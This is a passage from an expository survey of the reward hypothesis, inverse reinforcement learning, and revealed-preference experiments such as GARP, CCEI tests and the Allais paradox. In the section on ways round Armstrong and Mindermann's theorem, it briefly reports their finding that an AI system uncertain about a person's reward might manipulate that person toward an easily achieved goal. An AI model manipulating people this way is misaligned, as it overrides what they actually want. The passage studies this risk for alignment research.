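Bowling and colleagues express the axiom entirely in terms of lotteries, so strength of preference can be observed through an agent's choices. The simplest case is γ(t) = 1. Suppose a coin toss will give an agent either a good day or a bad day, and one of the two must begin with a minute's wait. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent about which day has the wait.

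Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a reward function r and a discount function γ exist such that expected utility ranks all the lotteries correctly and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is the history h with the step t added at the beginning, and the empty history has a utility of 0. They have also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The equation gives the value of a course of events as the reward for its opening step plus the discounted value of the rest. If A has a utility of 10 and B has 4, and t has a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.9, then t·A has a utility of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and t·B has −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. The gap has shrunk from 6 to 5.4, which is 0.9 times as large.

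The corridor task violates this axiom. Let A be a history of clockwise moves and B a history of anticlockwise moves. Alice prefers A after a clockwise step and B after an anticlockwise step. Multiplying one fixed gap by two nonnegative numbers can't give a positive result in one case and a negative result in the other.

The discount can differ from step to step. A discount of 0 makes everything afterwards irrelevant, as at the end of a game, and a discount of 1 gives the future full weight. Bowling and colleagues cite Silviu Pitis's earlier argument that a single fixed discount can't capture every preference that seems rational. A designer who uses one discount throughout can therefore express fewer goals than the theorem allows.

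The theorem also assumes that a goal must rank two policies equally if they produce the same histories. This excludes another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. Such a preference can be reasonable. An employer may well prefer a guard who would leave the vault alone to one who would rob it, even if neither ever gets the key. No reward for what happens can distinguish the two guards, because both produce the same history.

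### A goal with a limit

The failures so far, apart from the guard, come from missing memory. Goals with limits can fail for a different reason. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that many animal goals have limits, since an animal whose temperature or acidity goes too far in either direction will die. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping risk within a "survival budget". Suppose the animal wants as much food as possible at a risk of 10% or less, and has these options:

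| Option | Food | Risk | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in cover | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| Forage in the open | 10 | 20% | No |
| Toss a coin between them | 5 on average | 10% | Yes |

Staying ranks above foraging because foraging breaks the limit. Independence requires that this ranking hold when each option is mixed half and half with staying. Staying mixed with staying is still staying, and foraging mixed with staying is the coin toss, so staying would have to rank above the coin toss. But the toss is within the limit and brings more food, so it ranks above staying under this goal. It is also the best mixture, since any higher chance of foraging would take the risk above 10%.

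Continuity fails too. The toss ranks above staying, which ranks above foraging, so continuity requires that some mixture of the toss and certain foraging also rank above staying. But adding even a tiny chance of certain foraging to the toss breaks the limit.

A reward can at most include a penalty for risk. If each unit of food adds 1 and each percentage point of risk subtracts c, then staying is worth 0, foraging is worth 10 − 20c, and the coin toss is worth half as much as foraging. If c is below 0.5, foraging is best, which breaks the limit. If c is above 0.5, staying is best and the animal goes hungry. If c is 0.5, all three options tie, so the reward gives no reason to choose the toss over foraging. More memory wouldn't help, because there is only one decision and nothing to remember.

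Bowling and colleagues prove the same point with a slightly different example and conclude that goals of this kind don't always fit their definition of a goal. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that reward can't express what animals pursue, but whether this follows depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to each outing, tossing a coin doesn't help when the coin comes up "forage", because the animal then faces a 20% risk, whatever the odds were before the toss. A reward of 0 for staying and −1 for foraging expresses that goal. If the limit applies to the total risk over a season, the animal can forage on half the days, and reward can express the goal if the state records the risk taken so far.

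Independence fails only when the limit is on an average over possible outcomes, taken before the actual outcome is known. A regulator might well set such a limit on accidents across a fleet of cars, but it is less clear that an animal's body works this way.

### One signal or several

Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals and machines should have several separate reward signals. An animal has to deal with hunger, thirst and pain, and a self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy use and the risk of harm. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues respond that the weights keep changing, since food is worth more to an animal when it is hungry.

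Hamidi and Deacon reject the reward hypothesis, but they concede that a fixed formula can combine many drives into one number. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model does this. If the weights on the drives depend on hunger, the state can include hunger. So having many drives doesn't by itself rule out a single reward.

Some preferences cannot be expressed as a weighted sum, however. Suppose three routes score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for safety and speed. A passenger who judges a route by the worse of its two scores prefers the balanced one. But for any weights that add up to 1, the balanced route scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more, so no weighted sum ranks the balanced route first. A single utility function can still describe this passenger by assigning 4 to the balanced route and 0 to the others.

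Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rankings of policies based on their expected returns on several reward functions. They show that if a single Markov reward with the same states and discount reproduces such a ranking, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express a ranking that puts safety strictly first and uses speed only to break ties. Except in trivial cases, it also cannot express a ranking of policies by their worst score or by how many targets they meet.

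Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every pair of policies correctly. A weaker standard would only require it to make one desired policy optimal, and they show that a Markov reward can do this for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. They defend the stricter standard on the grounds that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. This is a good reason to require more than the right optimal policy, but a designer could tolerate many errors in ranking policies that training would never produce.

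A cautious person might prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Valuing each total by its square root produces this preference, because the certain option is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more, no Markov reward can make the return from every possible course of events equal the square root of the original return. But if the state includes the running total and there is no discounting, the designer can reward each step with the increase in the total's square root. Going from 4 to 9, for instance, gives a reward of 3 − 2 = 1. This kind of caution therefore only needs more memory, though adding memory doesn't help with attitudes to risk that violate independence.

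Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what must remain possible, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". In a known environment, a designer can find the states from which the agent cannot return and penalise it for entering them. No single reward function does this in every environment, so the designer must know the environment before choosing the rewards. They object that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in unfamiliar environments.

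*The Reward Hypothesis is False* treats the results on multiple objectives, risk and possibility as a refutation. It is right if "all goals" is read literally. Someone could still defend the hypothesis by counting only preferences that satisfy the axioms as goals, but they would then have to defend the axioms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) make a more practical point in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Anyone who writes a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, so they should know which goals this rules out. Completeness, for example, requires a ranking of a walk on the beach against breakfast.

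Thornley's agents, which can't rank the egg against the album, are a good example of preferences that no single reward can capture. Hamidi and Deacon's argument that completeness fails in nature, because evolution produces species that nobody can rank, such as grass and grasshoppers, is much weaker as an argument about agents. The lack of a ranking between two species does not show that any grasshopper is unable to rank its own options.

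Several reward signals can be useful even when one could express the goal. Suppose an outing earns 2 for food and 1 for water. A learner that receives only the total, 3, can't tell how much came from water. If water becomes twice as valuable, a learner that kept the parts separate can immediately revise the total to 4, while the other has to learn the new value from experience. Vamplew and colleagues add that a system with separate signals can explain which trade-off it made and ask for help when it faces an unfamiliar one. However, they accept that it still needs a rule for trading off the signals when it acts, and suggest that this could be a utility function.

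A single reward signal may also train a learner poorly. A forum post called *Reward Is Not Enough* describes a young songbird that has to learn to sing and decide how much time to spend practising. Good singing should bring more reward than bad singing, so that the song improves. But the worse the bird sings, the more rewarding practice should be, so that the bird keeps practising. The post considers rewarding improvement instead, but a bird that improves slowly would then get little reward for practice it badly needs. Two signals, one for the song and one for the decision to practise, would avoid the conflict. This argument is about the learner's internal workings, so the bird could still have the single overall goal of singing well.

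*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes eliminating the reward function. It argues that maximising reward makes an agent's plans hard to interpret and reuse, and that planning should start from explicit goals and constraints. Even a reward that expresses a goal perfectly might therefore be an inconvenient way to store it.

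### What the numbers stand for

Abel and Ho compare reward functions to sentences, which can differ in wording but mean the same thing. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they express the same preferences over policies. Their example is a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, rewards herself for improving on the previous day's time. If she gets 1 point for each minute she improves and loses nothing for slowing down, she can alternate between 250 and 240 minutes and collect 10 points every other day forever. If she also loses 1 point for each minute she slows down, the gains and losses cancel over each cycle. The daily rewards then help her without changing her goal, provided she adjusts them for any discounting.

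Identical rewards can also represent different preferences. At the fork, the same rewards favoured the right-hand or left-hand path depending on the discount, so the rewards alone don't specify which path the designer wants the robot to take.

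## Theorems on inferring an objective from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is the problem of inferring from a record of what someone did the reward they were maximising. It appeals to engineers because people can do many things, such as scrambling an egg, for which nobody knows how to write a reward.

Economists had worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice, mainly to forecast how people would respond to untried policies. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields. The largest application they know of is a Google Maps model of how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It was fitted to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

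People don't choose the same way every time, so most methods assume that they pick better options more often. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's value and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If someone takes cake three times out of four and salad otherwise, then

β × (U(cake) − U(salad)) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

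The data show only the difference between the two values, multiplied by an unknown β. They also don't show why the choices vary. Economists usually attribute the variation to passing influences that the observer can't see, while machine learning researchers often model the chooser as valuing variety in its own actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that with matching settings the two models predict exactly the same behaviour.

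### Many rewards, one behaviour

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. The scale of a reward is arbitrary, like that of a utility function, so if we double every reward for the robot at the fork, it still turns right.

Potential-based shaping is more troublesome. Choose any number Φ for each situation, called its potential, with 0 for the end of the episode. Then replace each reward r with

r + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

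When we add up the discounted rewards along a path, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. Only the starting potential is left. It lowers the return of every path from that start by the same amount, so the best path stays the best. At the fork, with γ = 0.9, we can choose potentials that move the whole prize to the beginning:

| Step | Original reward | Potential before and after | Shaped reward |
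| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, to the end | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Right, first step | 0 | 0, 2.7 | 0 + 0.9 × 2.7 − 0 = 2.43 |
| Right, second step | 0 | 2.7, 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 2.7 = 0 |
| Right, last step | 3 | 3, 0 | 3 + 0 − 3 = 0 |

A robot with the original rewards goes right to reach the prize at the end, while one with the shaped rewards goes right because the turn itself is rewarded. Watching them at this fork can't show which is which. Now suppose someone alters the right-hand path so that the second step ends the episode. The robot with the original rewards now expects 0 from going right and 1 from going left, so it goes left. The robot with the shaped rewards still expects 2.43 from going right, so it goes right.

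With ten situations and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find, but the choice probabilities supply only 20 independent numbers, because the three in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves ten unknowns, one per situation, which matches the one free number per situation in a potential. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) confirms that shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in the reward if people choose by the exponential rule and β and the discount are fixed. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous situations and actions, and adds that the reward could be anything wherever the observed person never goes.

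There are several ways to narrow the choice. One is to watch the same agent in two environments. Rawat and Rust report that this fixes the reward up to a constant if the environments work differently enough. Altering the right-hand path was an experiment of this kind. Another way is to assume the reward for one action in each situation. For example, a study of people reading serialised fiction set the reward for giving up to zero. If the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but may mispredict behaviour elsewhere. A third way, used in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to prefer simple rewards, including ones that are mostly zero. This can help, but not at the fork, because the original and shaped rewards each have two nonzero entries.

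Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this precise by defining a data source as good enough for a purpose if all the rewards it can't distinguish lead to the same result. Either reward is good enough for building a robot that will only ever work at the original fork. Predicting an AI system's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is much more demanding, especially as an observer may not know the system's model of the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible in that case, given everything the observer has seen.

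### A reward and a way of planning

These results assume that the person chooses well apart from random slips, which can't be quite right. Rawat and Rust point out that the chess program AlphaZero beats every human, so humans are not perfect optimisers. An observer who assumed they were would have to conclude that the players who lost wanted to lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, do not assume that people are rational. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the policy has to infer both R and p from it. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always produce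 that policy.

Suppose someone always picks cake over salad. At least three accounts fit:

| Account | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner | What would serve this person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Cake |
| Perfectly irrational cake-hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Salad |
| Chooser with no reward | 0 | 0 | Takes cake regardless | Nothing in particular |

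More data can't show which of the three accounts is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and all three accounts can be extended to match. This is worse than shaping, where a new environment could separate the candidates. The ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting lunch orders, since all three accounts give the same predictions, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to help the person get what they want.

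The natural response is that the cake-hater is a silly hypothesis and we should prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and show that this doesn't work:

- Take the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour. A short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns its program into one for the policy.
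- A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three accounts. For the rational one, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- So all three are within a few lines of the simplest possible account.

The rational account uses the same trick as the utility function for the twitching robot. Even if we found the true planner and reward, negating both would give the same behaviour, and the description would be barely longer.

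Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true account is probably longer than these three, because it has to include how strong each bias is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture, and the whole argument requires a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen account short. But the result about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it shows that simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

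### Ways round the theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people, who guess each other's wants all the time, must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. An observer could build in such assumptions, and the exponential rule already contains one. If β = 1, a person who takes cake three times out of four values it 1.1 more than salad. If β = −1, they value it 1.1 less, which makes them the cake-hater again. Requiring β to be positive is a modest assumption that rules out the cake-hater and gives a definite answer about which option the person prefers.

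But it handles systematic mistakes badly. If a person takes cake every day only because it is next to the till, each slice counts as further evidence under the rule that they love cake. Researchers can add known biases to the model, but they may miss some. They can also try to learn the biases from data, which again requires assumptions about what mistakes people make. Sometimes it is easier to assume the reward and infer the mistakes. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win, used the players' serves to estimate what they believed about their chances, and attributed their suboptimal play to distorted beliefs.

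Speech is another source of evidence. If the person by the till says every evening that they wish they had eaten salad, most of us would revise our view. But talking is also behaviour, and a perfectly irrational person who hates cake could say the opposite of whatever would help them, so we have to assume that people mostly mean what they say. That seems safer than assuming that they mostly do what is best for them, and it lets us learn about wishes they never act on.

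People's stated preferences depend on their beliefs. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, use the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly may prefer the cliff road, while someone with the same values who thinks it might swerve may not. In their experiment, changing participants' beliefs about what the system could do changed their stated preferences. An observer who models those beliefs can correct for some of this effect, but *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that ambiguity can remain even when the model of the person's beliefs is known exactly.

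The theorem covers only behaviour, so evidence about how a person reaches a decision might help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is even better. The two rewards are exact opposites, but anyone who could read her algorithm would see whether it uses the cards or Bob's confidence to predict who will win. Brains and neural networks are much harder to read than the short program in this example, whose variables have descriptive names.

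Finally, an observer can stay uncertain. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigns a probability to each possible reward and updates it with evidence. This works well when the candidates predict different behaviour. But the cake-lover and cake-hater hypotheses predict the same behaviour, so if they start at 90% and 10%, watching the person eat a thousand slices of cake won't change those probabilities. Uncertainty gives a helper a reason to ask questions and avoid irreversible actions, though the answers help only if the helper assumes something about how the person's words relate to their wants.

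Uncertainty about the reward can also backfire. Suppose an AI system thinks there is a 1% chance that whatever a person pursues after being manipulated is what they really want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system maximising expected reward might then manipulate the person into pursuing something very easy to achieve, if doing so only slightly reduces the reward under the more likely reward function.

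### What should the observer be looking for?

Even with the right assumptions, an observer must decide which human quantity to infer. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (Butlin, 2021) distinguishes people's choices, their evaluative attitudes (such as desires and considered judgements) and the reward function that their brains use for learning. The person by the till could choose cake, think salad better and have a reward function that favours sugar. Butlin assesses each measure by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it.

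Choices include mistakes, and considered judgements can change with trivial details such as the order of the questions. People learn their other values from the brain's reward function, so it might seem more fundamental. Butlin thinks a life high in this kind of reward could include food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It might also include learning, if making progress at learning is rewarding. But the brain generates its own reward signals, so a person whose brain was directly stimulated might receive a lot of reward without having a good life. The brain also seems to have several systems for learning values, and they may not share one reward function. Considered judgements seem the best of the three, because a person can notice and revise a hasty judgement but can't do that with a signal in the brain.

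Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that there is always a single quantity to recover. They accept that economists have had great success modelling people as maximising a utility function. But they argue that some human values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common scale, and that people construct preferences from their reasons and values instead of looking up existing ones.

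Someone deciding between a better job abroad and a home near an ageing parent may have no fixed way to weigh career against loyalty, and may settle what matters to them only by thinking the decision through. An observer who sees them stay could calculate how much more they valued being near their parent, but that number may not have existed before the decision. They might have gone if a friend had framed the question differently. Experimenters have measured inconsistencies in human choice that make this plausible, though some of these could be mistakes about settled preferences.

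Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would limit reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. Choosing a route seems to be one. For broader uses, they suggest models that allow gaps in preferences, such as utilities with several components, and models that learn what people mean by evaluative concepts. In their view, a general-purpose assistant should follow standards that suit its role and are negotiated by the people affected, and different systems could follow different standards.

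An assistant still has to act when its standards conflict. If it must be both honest and kind, it needs some way to decide between them, and a rule that settled every such conflict consistently might amount to a utility function after all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer this objection by saying that the rule needn't settle everything, since the assistant can sometimes leave the choice to the user. Another worry is that powerful groups could negotiate standards that suit them, whereas a person's preferences are at least their own.

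Learning standards from behaviour also runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If most drivers go 75 where the sign says 70, the standard might be 70, with many people breaking it, or it might be "about 75", with nearly everyone complying. We can't tell which from their speeds alone.

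## Choice experiments with people and animals

Checking whether any utility function fits someone's choices requires far fewer strong assumptions about how they choose than working out which function they have. Economists have run this check on students, shoppers and microscopic worms, and more recently on language models.

### A test for any utility function

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and on Tuesday the prices are swapped.

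| Day | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears | What the shopper buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 10 | 8 | 2 apples and 4 pears |
| Tuesday | 8 | 10 | 4 apples and 2 pears |

On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket and had 2 left for another pear. If they like more fruit better than less, Monday's purchase shows that they prefer Monday's basket. By the same reasoning, Tuesday's purchase shows that they prefer Tuesday's basket. Economists say that each basket is "revealed preferred" to the other. No utility function that rises with the amount of fruit fits both purchases.

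The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including ones that run through several purchases. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, define it with two relations. Write x R y if someone bought x when y cost no more, and x P y if y cost strictly less. Purchases satisfy GARP if they contain no chain

x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ with xₖ P x₁

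Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with the amount of each good will satisfy GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous, increasing utility function fits them all.

Afriat's theorem comes with a recipe for building the function. Suppose the shopper had bought the two baskets on the opposite days. They would have spent 8 each day, and the other basket would have cost 10, so there is no contradiction. For a apples and p pears, one function that fits is

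U(a, p) = the smaller of a + 2p and 2a + p

On Monday a basket costs a + 2p, so no basket within the shopper's budget of 8 can score more than 8, and the one they buy scores exactly 8. The same reasoning applies on Tuesday, when a basket costs 2a + p. The function is built entirely from the shop's prices, and the shopper need not have had anything like it in mind.

The test has to assume that more is better. Without that assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, a function that gives every basket the same number would fit any purchases. The test also requires one function to fit every purchase and to depend only on what is in the basket, which rules out functions like the one for the twitching robot.

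Real people make mistakes, so researchers usually measure how close someone's choices come to satisfying GARP. One measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). For a fraction e, a purchased basket counts as preferred only to baskets that cost at most e times what the person spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which the purchases satisfy GARP, so someone with no contradictions scores 1. The first shopper spent 10 when the other basket cost 8, so their CCEI is 0.8, and they may have wasted up to a fifth of their budget.

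### How consistent people are

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2010), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices on a screen, each time dividing a budget between two accounts. They knew that only one account would pay out and that each had an even chance. The prices of points in the two accounts changed from round to round, and at the end the computer picked one round and paid real money for it. People could score 1 whether they cautiously spread their points or boldly put everything in the cheaper account.

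The average CCEI was 0.881. Of the participants, 22.8% had no contradictions and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a common but arbitrary threshold. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people who picked points on the budget line at random, and these averaged 0.659. The real participants' average was therefore about two-thirds of the way from random choice to perfect consistency.

In the version of *Who Is (More) Rational?* published four years later, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) report that a consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. The association remained after they controlled for measures of the households' circumstances, preferences and beliefs. They conclude that the score reflects an ability people use in many kinds of decision.

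Perfect scores become rarer as the number of choices grows, because each new choice can contradict any earlier one. In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019) had 33 people make 108 choices each, and none satisfied GARP exactly. But their median score, converted to the CCEI's scale, was about 0.96, compared with 0.48 for simulated random choosers.

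The coffee drinker who could be led round in a circle had complete but circular preferences. With only two goods, any circle of purchases includes two that directly contradict each other, so an experiment needs at least three goods to detect circular preferences that involve no direct contradiction. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) gave students 50 choices among three accounts. About 84% of the students violated GARP, and each of them also made at least one pair of choices that directly contradicted each other. Stable circular preferences can't explain these direct contradictions, but slips or changes of mind could.

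### From the laboratory to the supermarket

*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who are consistent in an experiment are also consistent when they shop, as they should be if consistency is a general ability. The participants were 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, who made 22 investment choices like those in the Dutch study. The chain's records also showed what each customer had spent on meat and vegetables every month for two years. The average CCEI was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but customers' scores in the two settings were not correlated.

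The supermarket score is weaker evidence of utility maximisation than it looks. Chen and colleagues shuffled the share of each person's spending that went to each good among the rounds or months. If the real data scored higher than at least 95% of the shuffles, they classed the person as an approximate utility maximiser. In the experiment 77% of people met this standard, but in the supermarket only 23% did. A household that spends about 60% of its food budget on meat every month would get a high CCEI however its shares were shuffled, so we learn little from its score about how it responds to prices.

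Shopping records are also harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues had to reconstruct the prices each customer faced, and tastes changed with the seasons, shifting towards vegetables in spring. That shift would be inconsistent with a single utility function over meat and vegetables, but a function that also included the season could allow for it.

They also gave another 302 customers three tasks: investing, sharing money with a stranger, and dividing a budget between ham and tomatoes. Scores on investing correlated at 0.41 with scores on sharing and 0.31 with scores on food, while sharing and food correlated at 0.25. Part of the correlation may come from participants using the same rule of thumb on similar screens. About a quarter of participants stayed near the middle option when the two prices were similar. Of those who did so when investing, 45% also did so when sharing, compared with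 20% of the others.

These results make it doubtful that there is one general ability to choose consistently. Customers who scored higher on a reasoning test made fewer plainly inferior investments but were no more consistent in the supermarket. Frequent shoppers were more consistent in the supermarket but not in the experiment. The link with wealth could still be real, since skill at abstract problems about money may help people save and invest. Wealthier people might also have had more practice at such problems.

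### Passing without a utility function

One participant in Kurtz-David and colleagues' experiment spent about the same amount on each account, whatever the prices. Anyone who follows that rule exactly gets a CCEI of 1, because it leads to the same purchases as maximising the product of the two quantities. For example, someone with a budget of 12 and prices of 1 and 2 would buy 6 units of the first and 3 of the second, giving a product of 18, the highest the budget allows. The person only has to divide the budget in half. Chen and colleagues cite work by Geoffroy de Clippel and others in which people whose choices fitted utility maximisation often relied on rules of thumb like this.

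The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023), Katzen, Chung and colleagues offered individual worms two kinds of bacteria, one of which makes worms grow faster. They varied their relative abundance, which played the role of prices, and used electrical recordings to measure how much of each the worm ate. The worms' choices satisfied GARP, and a utility function that economists often use for human consumers fitted them well. The researchers conclude that the worms behave "as if" they were maximising utility.

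The worms find better food partly by how they steer. As a worm crawls, it swings its head from side to side and bends further towards the side where an attractive smell is getting stronger. Sensory neurons that influence these movements respond differently to the two foods, and the difference is larger after the worm has eaten both. Katzen and colleagues suggest that these neurons may belong to a system that assigns values to foods. That would be some evidence for the mechanism claim, but it comes from the neuron recordings, not from GARP. A worm could steer towards the stronger smell without comparing one possible meal with another.

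Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, draw a much stronger conclusion from similar data. They described a war that one country was sure to win and asked people how many enemy civilians that country should sacrifice to save soldiers on both sides. In one version, 6 million soldiers would die if all the civilians were spared, while killing 4 million civilians would save nearly all the soldiers. The numbers varied across 21 scenarios. Many people chose a compromise, and their answers satisfied GARP. Guzmán and colleagues infer that the mind unconsciously builds a function that scores how right each option is, and then the mind picks the option with the highest score.

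The compromises are good evidence against a theory that one part of the mind absolutely forbids killing civilians and nothing can weigh that ban against other values. But someone who always spared half the civilians would also satisfy GARP, for the same reason as the person who splits every budget in half. To rule out fixed rules like these, researchers need to know how people's answers change, as well as whether they are consistent.

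### The Allais paradox

GARP says nothing about probabilities, and expected utility does. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed two questions to challenge it:

| Question | Safer option | Riskier option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | A: 100 million francs for certain | B: 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | C: 11% chance of 100 million, 89% chance of nothing | D: 10% chance of 500 million, 90% chance of nothing |

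Many people choose A and D. To see the problem, give nothing a utility of 0, 100 million a utility of 1 and 500 million a utility of v. Preferring A to B requires

1 > 0.1v + 0.89, so v < 1.1

Preferring D to C requires

0.1v > 0.11, so v > 1.1

No value of v satisfies both. Removing an 89% chance of 100 million from both options in the first question gives the second question, and by the independence axiom this change should not reverse anyone's preference. Choosing B and C also violates expected utility, in the opposite direction.

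Someone who chose A and D could reply, like the parent who wanted a fair toss, that the outcomes should be described more fully, because winning nothing is worse after turning down a guaranteed fortune.

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 83 experiments from 30 articles, with 9,152 observations in total. The results varied enormously, as these six experiments show:

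| Experiment | People | Fit expected utility | Allais pattern (A and D) | Reverse (B and C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imaginary millions | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Imaginary millions, with each gamble described in three steps | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Imaginary millions, Dutch public | 401 | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Real prizes up to about $28, Dutch public | 524 | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
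| Real prizes up to about $28, students in a laboratory | 74 | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Real prizes up to about $23, with different odds | 155 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

The odds in the last experiment help explain the reversal. Compared with A, Allais's option B turns nearly all of an 11% chance of the middle prize into a chance of the top prize. When experimenters split that 11% about equally between the top prize and nothing, the reverse pattern tends to be more common. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) quotes the same team's finding that 16% of choices in experiments with real money showed the Allais pattern.

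Blavatskyy and colleagues call the Allais paradox "fragile". This fairly describes the Allais pattern, but it only partly supports expected utility theory, because most people in the last experiment violated the theory in the opposite direction.

### Is it only noise?

Allais described a second pattern, now called the common ratio effect. Suppose the first choice is between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40. The second choice is between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40, so both chances are a quarter of what they were. Someone who maximises expected utility must pick the $30 option both times or the $40 option both times. But many people take the certain $30 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $40 in the second.

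Random slips could produce this pattern even if people's underlying preferences satisfy expected utility. Suppose people choose by the exponential rule from inverse reinforcement learning and take the certain $30 three times out of four. Dividing the chances of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so slips become more common and people choose the $30 option only about 57% of the time. If the slips are independent, about 32% of pairs of choices then show the common ratio effect and 14% show the reverse.

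Christina McGranaghan and colleagues raised this problem in 2024 and asked people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them. They found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that noise can also bias the valuation test. They recommend checking whether the more popular option changes between the two questions. In the example above, the same option is more popular in both, with 75% and 57%, so their test correctly finds no violation.

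This stricter test found the common ratio effect in 41% of 143 earlier experiments and the reverse in 7%. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own data, it found each in 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid say the difference arose partly because earlier researchers had mostly used odds and prizes that tend to produce the effect. Noise therefore doesn't explain all the results, but the rates from the older experiments aren't a reliable guide to everyday choices.

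### Preference reversals

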